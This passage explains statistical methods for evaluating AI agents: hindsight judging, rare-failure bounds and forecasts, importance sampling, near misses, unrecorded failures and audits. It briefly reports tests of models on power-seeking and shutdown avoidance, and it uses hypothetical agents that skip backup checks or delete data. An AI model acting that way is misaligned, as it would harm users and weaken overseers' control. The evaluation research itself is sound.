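After a run ends, an evaluator can use the recorded outcome to judge the steps that led to it. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TASTE-Bench, a benchmark built from such judgments. Each question shows the model a task, the record of a run up to a decision, and two possible directions. The model has to pick the direction that turned out better without seeing what followed.

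Some questions come from pairs of attempts at the same task that took different directions, where one succeeded and the other failed. The rest come from single runs in which the agent failed with one direction and then succeeded with another. In one question, an agent has to repair a language model with a corrupted table of word representations. It can retrain the table or try multiplying all its values by various constants. The attempt that retrained the table cut the model's prediction error from about 10.5 to 7.4, while the other reached only 10.1.

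Pan and colleagues started with 3,809 runs on software and machine-learning tasks. A language model proposed 4,657 questions from these runs and rejected most of them, including any where the difference in results seemed to come from luck or a crash. Pan and colleagues then tested the remaining questions on four other models. They dropped questions that all four could answer from the wording of the options alone, and kept only those where all four agreed with the answer after reading the full record. This left 502 questions.

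Each model answered every question twice, with the options in both orders, and had to be right both times, so guessing would score 25 percent. The best of 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 percent. Accuracy depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. The models averaged 62.3 percent when a decisive fact was already visible before the choice, but 21.0 percent when it took substantial further work to show which direction was better. In tests on two models, letting them reason more made almost no difference.

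Pan and colleagues interpret the decline as a failure to predict later work. However, the 21.0 percent may partly reflect missing information rather than poor judgment, because choosing the worse direction was not a bad decision if nothing available at the time favored the better one.

Two people checked the answers to 100 of the questions after seeing summaries of what followed. They agreed with the benchmark in 170 of the 172 judgments where they stated a preference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers knew which direction had succeeded, and outcome bias alone would lead them to agree.

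In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model judge's ratings of each action change when the judge is shown what happened next. The judge, a model called JEV that returns scores instead of text, rated whether each of 2,849 actions in 167 ALFWorld runs had helped achieve the goal. The researchers showed it either only the run up to the action or progressively more of what followed. Including the immediate response to each action changed the action's rank within its run by an average of 1.95 places, and including the whole run changed it by 3.30 places. These figures measure how much the judgments changed, not whether they improved.

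One run shows how hindsight can help a judge score an agent's steps. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it put the mug there cold, then took it out and heated it. Before seeing what followed, the judge scored putting the cold mug in the cabinet at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. With the whole run visible, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76. The premature step still scored fairly high, but opening the microwave, which the task required, now scored higher.

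The wording of the question also affected the judge's scores. In a separate set of 462 runs, Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared actions that completed part of the task with actions that changed nothing. The judge scored the useful actions 0.36 higher on average when asked whether each action had helped, but only 0.05 higher when asked whether the task would succeed after the action. A judge that can see how a run ended can give the same answer to the second question at every step, so its scores largely repeat the result.

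They also used the scores to train a small model. On ALFWorld, it succeeded in 82.9 percent of tasks when the judge saw whole runs and assessed whether each action had helped, compared with 72.8 percent when training used only final results. With judges that saw only the run so far, it succeeded in 78.3 and 79.0 percent, so most of the gain didn't require hindsight. When the judge saw the whole run but was asked about success, the rate was 69.3 percent, worse than with no judge. All these runs had at most 30 actions, far fewer than many software tasks require.

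Tan and colleagues use hindsight in a more formal way. Their *hindsight ratio* compares how likely an action is once the successful ending is known with how likely it was beforehand. By Bayes' rule, this equals the factor by which the action changed the chance of success:

P(a | s, success) / P(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Here *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. If an agent takes an action 20 percent of the time in some situation, but 40 percent of the time in the runs that go on to succeed, the ratio is 2, so the action doubles the agent's average chance of success there. Tan and colleagues give the model the run's outcome, measure the probability it then assigns to each action, and compare this with the average for the run. Compared with GRPO, training on these estimates raised success from 77.6 to 91.4 percent on ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 73.8 percent on WebShop.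 The estimates may still contain hindsight bias, because the model is given the outcome.

Evaluators can also test agents on decisions whose consequences are already on record. ReLiveGym, built by Jin and colleagues, is an environment that replays news, market prices, company filings and social media from March to June 2026 on a simulated clock. An agent sees only what was available at each moment, while the evaluator already has the later results. The eight tasks include warning of sudden price moves on prediction markets, recommending online posts before they become popular, and reporting asset prices every hour. The best agents handled routine tasks easily, and several of them compiled a daily digest of popular posts without a mistake. But the best average score on the price warnings was 16.8 out of 100, on a measure combining the share of moves an agent caught with the share of its warnings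 that were right.

This replay removes the wait without relying on a model's predictions about the future. It works because the news and prices in the environment unfold the same way whatever the agent does. It can't show the consequences of an action that would have changed events, such as a large trade or a database migration.

### Whether hindsight lets luck back in

Judging steps by how a run ended can bring back outcome bias, because the ending also depends on luck. In ReLiveGym, among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same setup accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or how the agent scheduled its work. Some of these differences came from the agent's own decisions. When predicting popular posts, a run that checked for new posts every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs of the same model that checked every six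 hours scored 38.

The usual reply is to continue many times from the same point and compare averages. Suppose direction A leads to success 60 percent of the time and direction B 50 percent. With one continuation of each, the chance that only A succeeds is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent, and the chance that only B succeeds is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent. When the results differ, they therefore favor the worse direction 40 percent of the time. With *n* continuations of each, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

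√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n]

With 100 continuations of each direction, this is 7 percentage points, and the worse direction comes out ahead about 8 percent of the time. With 400 of each, the worse direction comes out ahead about 0.2 percent of the time. If the directions differ greatly, far fewer continuations are enough. For success rates of 90 and 10 percent, even a single pair of continuations with different outcomes favors the worse direction only about 1 percent of the time.

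Liu, Kai and colleagues based their reference values on several continuations per action. TASTE-Bench has only one recorded continuation for each direction, or a single run that tried both, so it relies on filters to remove lucky results, and those filters are models that know the outcome. Another experiment by Pan and colleagues gives a better reason to trust the answers. An agent attempted 41 software tasks with and without advice based on the benchmark's answers, and the advice raised its success rate from 14.6 to 39.0 percent. If the answers had mostly reflected luck, following them in new runs would have helped much less. However, the advice came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so it may also have revealed part of the solution.

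Even an unlimited number of continuations can't remove the luck in facts the agent doesn't know, because every continuation starts with those same facts. Suppose a migration agent skips the restore test when the backup happens to be complete. Every continuation starts with that complete backup, so skipping the test never causes a loss and looks like a harmless way to save time. In the expected utility formula, the continuations keep the true state *s* fixed, but the quality of the decision depends on every state the agent couldn't rule out, weighted by P(s | I).

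To remove this kind of luck, the evaluator must also vary the hidden facts, for instance by using many migrations that look the same to the agent but have different backups. Even then, a few hundred migrations will probably be too few to reveal a loss as rare as the careless agent's.

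## Judging decisions whose bad results are rare

The careless migration agent loses records in 1 of 2,000 migrations. A reviewer who watches 200 migrations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no loss, even after waiting for every loss to surface. The reviewer can still calculate which failure rates a record with no losses makes implausible, and can look for evidence about failures that haven't happened yet.

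### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians draw the line at a probability of 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

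p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the formula the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication.

After 200 clean migrations, the upper bound on the loss rate is 1.5 percent. The company needs about 6,000 clean migrations to support a loss rate below 1 in 2,000, and about 60,000 to support one below 1 in 20,000. If one loss occurs in n migrations, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 95,000 migrations to support a rate below 1 in 20,000.

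An agent that only just meets the standard will usually fail this test. If its true loss rate is exactly 1 in 20,000, it has a 5 percent chance of completing 60,000 migrations without a loss. An agent ten times as reliable has a 74 percent chance.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. A company that used it for planning after 200 clean migrations would expect three losses in the next 200, 30 times as many as the careless agent's true rate implies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the clean record with whatever else is known. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the excess caution grows when people combine several bounds. Suppose an agent uses ten tools in every run, and none of them fails in *n* runs. Applying the rule to each tool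 and adding the results gives a bound of 30/n, although the same runs support a bound of 3/n on the chance of any failure in a run.

The derivation assumes that runs are independent and the failure rate is constant, and tests of agents often meet neither condition. Suppose a company runs its agent 100 times on each of 600 test databases, and whether the agent loses records depends almost entirely on the database. If all 60,000 runs are clean, they provide little more evidence than 600 independent runs would, so the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 20,000.

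Conditions can also differ between testing and use. The refund agent that pays twice when two messages arrive in the same second would pass every test in which the simulated customer waits for a reply. A new version of the model may also fail more often than the old one, so strictly speaking the count of runs starts again with each version. A developer who updates the model every few weeks may never complete 60,000 runs on any one version.

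### How far self-driving cars have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

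Real cars will have some failures, and measuring a rate or showing an improvement takes much longer:

| What the test has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles for deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Miles for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
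| The rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers (with an 80 percent chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the System Safety mailing list, objects that this ignores everything about a car except its mileage, since nobody would build one without other grounds for confidence. The post considers how much the driving adds to those grounds, but still finds strong claims hard to prove because the answer depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand.

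Driverless taxis have since made some of these rates measurable. Waymo has the most data, as its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The more common outcomes became measurable first. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a study at 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer crashes with reported injuries than for human drivers, and that a study at 56.7 million miles could also compare types of crash. At 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

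Waymo still hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Results for single cities can also be inconclusive. In Atlanta, Waymo reported no serious crashes over a distance in which a typical driver would have had about 1.2. A driver with that average rate would have none over the same distance about 30 percent of the time.

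These figures combine all of Waymo's software versions, since splitting them would leave too few miles for each. The current version is therefore judged partly on the record of earlier ones. Quartz (2026) adds that the taxis drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners.

### Why an average score hides rare harm

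Counting all failures together would provide evidence faster, but most failures are minor. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. A total that mixes these with serious crashes is a poor measure of safety.

What matters for a decision is the expected harm, which weights each kind of failure by its severity:

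expected harm = Σ P(failure) × severity

Suppose a lost set of records costs the company $1 million, and a migration that finishes late costs $100. The careful agent finishes late in 4 percent of migrations because it tests its backups, and the careless agent in 1 percent. The careful agent's expected harm per migration is 0.04 × $100 + $1,000,000/20,000 = $54. For the careless agent it is 0.01 × $100 + $1,000,000/2,000 = $501. But a grader that counts late migrations as failures gives the careful agent 96 percent and the careless one 99 percent. Even if the grader noticed every loss, the careless agent's score would fall by only 0.05 points. (The costs and the shares of late migrations are invented.)

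How many times an agent will be run also matters. An agent that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could, by the rule of three, still fail once in 333 runs, or 3,000 times in a million runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which are used so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent later.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

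A test with no failures may still contain information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Because a model's answers vary, a query that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one in every thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. Their method works as follows:

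1. Draw a sample of queries, usually 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*. An evaluator can sample many answers and count, or, for one specific answer, calculate *p* directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with *p*.
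4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the score that only 1 in *n* queries exceeds, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which log S is close to a straight line at high scores.

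An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Making the query ten times rarer has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent shrinks by a third at each further tenfold step, to 2.67 for 1 query in 10,000 and 1.78 for 1 in 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore 10^−1.78, or about 1.7 percent, which means the model would produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts at that query. Testers who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

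The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen risk. We can also use it to estimate the chance that the model fails at least once when it answers each of the *n* queries once, which is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). This chance can be high even if no single query is particularly risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of using only the ten highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low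 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method using the ten highest scores.

They also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instructions in the test sample had raised the probability of the bad action above 0.5, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. This test is closer to an agent's decisions, but a model may act differently in a long task than it answers in a multiple-choice question.

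The forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries in use, which can change as people who want to misuse a model adapt their requests and customers find new uses for it. The method also needs a sample large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Even then, a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to chance. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so anyone forecasting for billions of queries has to assume that the line continues.

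For an agent, each query becomes a starting situation, and the elicitation probability is the share of runs from that situation that end badly. Estimating it may take hundreds of long runs per situation. If all the test databases have complete backups, every elicitation probability is zero and there is no line to extend. The method is therefore most likely to miss failures that arise in situations the test didn't include. It can also predict failures that will never happen if the true probabilities level off beyond the sample.

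### Searching for failures

Evaluators can also make dangerous situations more common in tests than they are in use. In *Rigorous agent evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues tested agents that drove simulated cars or controlled simulated humanoids. Since good agents rarely failed, the researchers used weaker agents, which failed more often, to learn which situations were dangerous, and then concentrated their tests on those situations. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses a related problem for language models, using a brief first round of tests to choose which prompts to test again in depth.

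*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure through a search doesn't show how often the failure would occur. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

*Importance sampling* corrects for the first error by weighting each failure according to how much more common the test made it. If *p(y)* is the probability of a run *y* in normal use and *q(y)* its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate from *N* test runs is

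(1/N) Σ [p(y) / q(y)] × Φ(y)

where Φ(y) is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise.

The refund agent pays twice when two messages arrive in the same second, which happens in 1 of 5,000 conversations. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary conversations has only an 18 percent chance of seeing a double payment. Suppose the tester makes two messages arrive in the same second in half the conversations. About 500 of the 1,000 then end in a double payment, each with a weight of 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004. The estimated rate is 500 × 0.0004/1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate of 1 in 5,000.

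Now suppose the agent also pays twice when the payment service times out, which happens in 1 of 2,000 real conversations. The true failure rate is then 7 in 10,000. If time-outs occur in one in a million of the tester's conversations, the tester will almost certainly not see one and will still report 1 in 5,000. If one did occur, its weight would be 0.0005/0.000001 = 500, and the estimated failure rate would jump to about 50 percent. The estimate is correct on average, but it is nearly always too low and occasionally far too high.

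*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses defensive sampling, a partial remedy that mixes some ordinary cases into the test. If a tenth of the conversations come from normal traffic, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the extremely high estimates. But a sample of 100 ordinary conversations still has only about a 5 percent chance of including a time-out.

Researchers have recently applied importance sampling to language models. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next word, and searched for inputs that made that word more likely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the input fixed and estimates how often randomness in the model's output leads to a failure.

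Yang and colleagues train an altered copy of the model to produce the failure more often. Since most failures are too rare to provide training examples, they train the copy on a related signal. For an agent that might gain elevated permissions and then delete important data, the signal could be how likely the model is to issue a delete command. This also makes harmless deletions more common, which wastes some samples but does little other harm. A signal that missed some ways of deleting data would be worse, because the copy might hardly ever use them. A second training term keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original model. They then sample from the copy and weight the results by how likely the original was to produce them.

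They tested the method on more than 300 events in text from two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. For one set of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of the estimates for GPT-2 were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events rarer than 10⁻⁷.

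Yang and colleagues have agents in mind, but their method is harder to use on long runs. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. If the original gives each token a probability only 1 percent higher than the copy does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. An agent's run may contain many times that number of tokens. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need to train a copy. At intervals, they shift their sampling towards the unfinished outputs that seem most likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal activity.

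Importance sampling gives unrealistic failures very little weight, so they hardly affect the estimate, but it doesn't correct for overlooked failures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove from the observed weights that the copy covers every route to the failure. An estimate can therefore look stable because all the samples take the same route.

### Near misses

A *near miss* is a run in which a danger arose but did no harm. The unchecked deletion at PocketOS would have been one if the volume had been unused. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can provide evidence much sooner.

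They are most informative when the harm can occur only through them, and when an evaluator can estimate how often they lead to it. In the migration example, an agent loses records if a migration fails partway and the backup is incomplete:

P(loss) = P(fails partway) × P(backup incomplete, given that it fails partway)

Suppose 1 in 100 of the careless agent's migrations fails partway and 1 in 20 of its backups is incomplete, which together give the loss rate of 1 in 2,000. In 500 migrations, an evaluator who tests the backups afterwards can expect to find 25 incomplete ones and 5 migrations that failed partway, but only 0.25 losses. The evaluator can use the first two counts to estimate the loss rate roughly before any loss has occurred. Counting how often the agent skipped the restore test would provide even more data, because every migration adds an observation.

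The calculation assumes that incomplete backups are as common in failed migrations as in others, but a very large database might cause both a failed migration and an incomplete backup. If half of failed migrations had incomplete backups, the loss rate would be 1 in 200, ten times the estimate. An evaluator couldn't detect this error from the two separate counts.

Minor incidents can also have different causes from serious ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* describes a study covering 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's taxis had 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers but 80 percent fewer crashes with reported injuries. Using the first figure to predict the second would have underestimated the reduction in injury crashes. Counting every irregularity in an agent's behavior as a near miss can similarly raise alarm about failures that would never occur in use. A failure that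 happens in a single step, such as that deletion, may have no near misses before it.

People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley found that people rated a manager whose project had escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose project had simply succeeded. People who knew that earlier attempts had escaped harm were also more willing to take the same risk, although the probability of harm hadn't changed. This resembles outcome bias, since a near miss is often the good result of a bad decision.

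Whether a near miss is reassuring depends on what prevented the harm. If a restore test shows that a backup is incomplete and the agent makes a new one, a safeguard has worked and will probably work again. If the backup was incomplete but the migration happened not to fail, the agent was lucky, and the next migration carries the same risk.

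## Bad results that nobody records

The company in the migration example never learns of some losses, and it couldn't find out how many by waiting longer or running more migrations. To estimate that number, an evaluator has to treat hidden outcomes as missing data and ask why they are missing.

### Failure rates and detection rates

If nobody reports failures that didn't happen, then

recorded failure rate = true failure rate × detection rate

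The careless migration agent causes a loss in 1 of every 2,000 migrations, and the company discovers 30 percent of these losses, so it records about one loss per 6,700 migrations. An agent more than three times as reliable would produce the same records at a company that discovered every loss.

The recorded failure rate can change because the agent fails more or less often, or because a different share of its failures is recorded. Suppose complaints about wrongly refused refunds fall from 30 a month to 15, while the number of conversations stays the same. The agent may be making half as many mistakes, or the same number of mistakes may be producing half as many complaints, perhaps because the company moved its complaint form to a page that few customers find. Reports can also rise while the agent improves. If the true number of failures falls from 200 to 100 a month and the detection rate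 rises from 10 to 30 percent, reports rise from 20 to 30. Because better monitoring can increase reports, a team that has to keep them down has a reason not to improve its monitoring.

The detection rate usually depends on several steps. Suppose customers notice 75 percent of lost records and report 80 percent of the losses they notice, and the company traces half of those reports to a migration. The detection rate is then 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 30 percent. The rate at each step can differ between agents. For example, an agent whose customers employ accountants will probably have more of its errors reported than an equally good agent whose customers don't.

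### When missing results are harmless

Suppose a storage fault erases the results of 30 percent of an agent's runs at random. The remaining results are a smaller random sample, so the failure rate among them is still correct on average. Statisticians call the erased results *missing completely at random*.

A weaker condition is often enough. Let Y be the result of a run, X the recorded features of the run, and R = 1 if the evaluator observes the result. Results are *missing at random* if

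P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X)

*Inverse-probability weighting* can correct a failure rate when some kinds of runs are checked more often than others, provided that failures are as likely to be checked as successes among runs with the same recorded features. Suppose a support agent closes 1,000 complex tickets and 9,000 simple ones. The company checks half of the complex tickets and finds that the agent closed 25 of those 500 without solving the problem. It checks a tenth of the simple ones and finds 9 such failures among 900. The failure rate among all checked tickets is 34/1,400, or 2.4 percent, which is too high because the company checked a larger share of the complex tickets. Weighting corrects this by counting each complex failure twice and each simple failure ten times, which gives a rate of (25 × 2 + 9 × 10)/10,000 = 1.4 percent.

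The correction also requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. If the company never checks simple tickets, giving more weight to the tickets it does check cannot make up for the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is often missing when people's decisions determine which results exist. For instance, some defendants are ineligible for bail, so nobody observes how they would have behaved if released.

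Results are *missing not at random* if the result itself affects whether anyone observes it, even among runs with the same recorded features. A customer wrongly refused a refund may complain, but one who receives the same refund twice has little reason to. Weighting the observed results by the recorded features can't correct for this.

Companies usually count an agent's run as a success until someone complains, so an unreported failure is recorded as a success rather than as missing data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies a similar problem, called disparate censorship, in medical data. Hospitals test some groups of patients less often than others, so a model that treats untested patients as healthy underestimates how often the less-tested groups are ill.

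Researchers in positive-unlabeled learning work with data in which some positive cases are labeled and all other cases are unlabeled. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* defines a propensity score, e(x) = P(s = 1 | x, y = +1), which is the chance that a positive case with features x receives a label. If the positive cases are an agent's failures and the labels are reports, e(x) is the detection rate for failures with those features. The survey gives the example of a sick person, whose chance of seeing a doctor depends on their income and how severe their symptoms are. Customers probably report large losses more often than small ones, so the reported failures are not a representative sample of all failures.

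### When the decision determines which results exist

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from observing whether it was right. In American courts, a judge decides whether a defendant can go free before trial. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether they would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a defendant may also stay in jail because they don't pay the bail the judge set, so their release doesn't depend only on the judge's choices.

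The problem makes it hard to evaluate an algorithm that would release different people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that, more generally, the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. Evaluators can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because a judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the record, such as their behavior in the courtroom. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such private information makes evaluations misleading. Other ways to fill in the missing results have similar weaknesses, and *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) concludes that all of them depend on assumptions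 nobody can verify.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way around this, called *contraction*, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It relies on differences in leniency between judges. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, all judges see a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's record includes results for the kind of people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. The method works as follows:

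1. Take the defendants whom a lenient judge released, and have the algorithm rank them by risk.
2. Remove the riskiest ones, as if the algorithm had jailed them, until the share of defendants released is the same as the stricter judge's.
3. Compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of the stricter judge's did.

In an invented example, each judge sees 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900. The stricter judge releases 800, of whom 120 fail to appear. The algorithm picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to detain, and 90 of the remaining 800 fail to appear. The algorithm has done better at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

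In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's, using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges along with other statistical methods. In a policy simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

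Contraction can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter. If the algorithm would release someone whom even the most lenient judge jailed, an evaluator still has to assume what that person would have done if released. The comparison also fails if the court sends the more dangerous defendants to particular judges.

### Agents that reject claims or close tickets

When an agent screens insurance claims, some of its mistakes may never be recorded. An auditor may later discover that it paid an invalid claim, but if it rejects a valid one and the claimant gives up, the file looks the same as that of a correctly rejected claim. Likewise, when a support agent closes a ticket without solving the problem, a customer who gives up looks the same in the records as one who is satisfied.

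Errors that leave a trace then count for more than errors that don't. Suppose a lenient and a strict agent each handle 10,000 similar claims, and the insurer discovers half of the wrong payments but only 2 percent of the wrong rejections. (These figures are also invented.)

| | Lenient agent | Strict agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims paid | 200 | 50 |
| Valid claims rejected | 100 | 900 |
| All errors | 300 | 950 |
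| Errors the insurer discovers | 102 | 43 |

The strict agent makes more than three times as many errors as the other agent, but the insurer knows of fewer than half as many of its errors. An insurer that compared the agents by their known errors would choose the strict one, which wrongly rejects nine times as many claims.

An agent's decisions are in one way easier to correct for than a judge's. The transcript records the documents the agent received, so an evaluator can compare claims on nearly everything it could have used. But overlap between paid and rejected claims may be harder to get. If an agent rejects every claim that lacks a receipt, the insurer has no paid claims without receipts to compare with the rejected ones. Whether a rejected claimant appeals also depends on things that aren't in the transcript, such as how much the claimant needs the money.

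An evaluator can calculate a range for an agent's error rate without assuming anything about the unrecorded results. Suppose an agent pays 9,000 of 10,000 claims, and a thorough check shows that 180 of the payments were wrong. If the insurer knows nothing about the 1,000 rejected claims, anywhere from none to all of the rejections may be wrong, so the agent's error rate is between 1.8 and 11.8 percent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar ranges for cases where the decision maker knew more than the record shows. To get a single estimate, it assumes that results are missing at random given the recorded features and that there is overlap.

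Expert opinion can sometimes replace a result nobody can observe. In neurology, a doctor's forecast can influence a patient's treatment, which can determine whether anyone learns if the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore uses experts' judgments of what would have happened. An insurer could similarly ask experienced staff which rejections were right, but it would miss any mistake the staff share with the agent.

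Insurers have a better option than courts because they can reopen a rejected claim at little risk to anyone. Suppose the insurer sends a random 1 in 20 of the strict agent's rejected claims to a specialist for a full review. The specialist should find about 45 valid claims, and multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 900 wrong rejections. The insurer could also assign claims at random to versions of the agent with different standards and use contraction to test a new version.

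### Random audits

A random audit can also measure the detection rate. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and the company receives reports of 12 failures. The company picks 400 of the other 9,988 runs at random, examines them closely and finds 6 more failures. This is 1.5 percent of the audited runs, which implies about 150 failures among the runs without a report. The total is about 162, so the detection rate is 12/162, or 7.4 percent. The estimated failure rate is 1.6 percent, more than 13 times the recorded rate of 0.12 percent.

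The estimate is imprecise because the audit found only six failures. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of failures among unreported runs is 0.55 to 3.2 percent, or about 55 to 320 unreported failures. At those limits, the company would learn of about 18 or 4 percent of all failures, so most go unreported in either case. If the auditors had found none, the rule of three would still have given an upper limit of about 75 unreported failures.

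Random audits are inefficient when failures are very rare. An audit of 400 of the careless agent's migrations would probably find no losses. But the agent loses records only when a migration fails partway, which happens in about 100 of every 10,000 migrations, so an auditor could examine only those 100 and expect to find all five losses. The company should still audit a random sample of the other migrations, in case records can also be lost in a way it hasn't thought of.

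The calculation assumes that the company chooses runs at random from all those without a report. It would be wrong if, for example, runs that crashed left no transcript and the auditors skipped them. It also assumes that auditors judge every run correctly. If they recognize only half of the failures they review, the six they found imply about 300 unreported failures instead of 150. If they recognize every failure but also flag 1 in 100 sound runs, about four of the six are probably false alarms, and the estimate falls to about 50. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare, because there are so many sound runs to misjudge. A company that uses a model judge as its auditor therefore needs to measure both kinds of error, by having people check a sample of the runs the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

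### Planted faults

An evaluator can find out how many failures reviewers miss by planting some, a method software engineers call *error seeding*. The evaluator adds known faults to copies of sound runs, as Mohammadi did to test a model judge, and mixes the copies with the runs under review without telling the reviewers which runs were altered.

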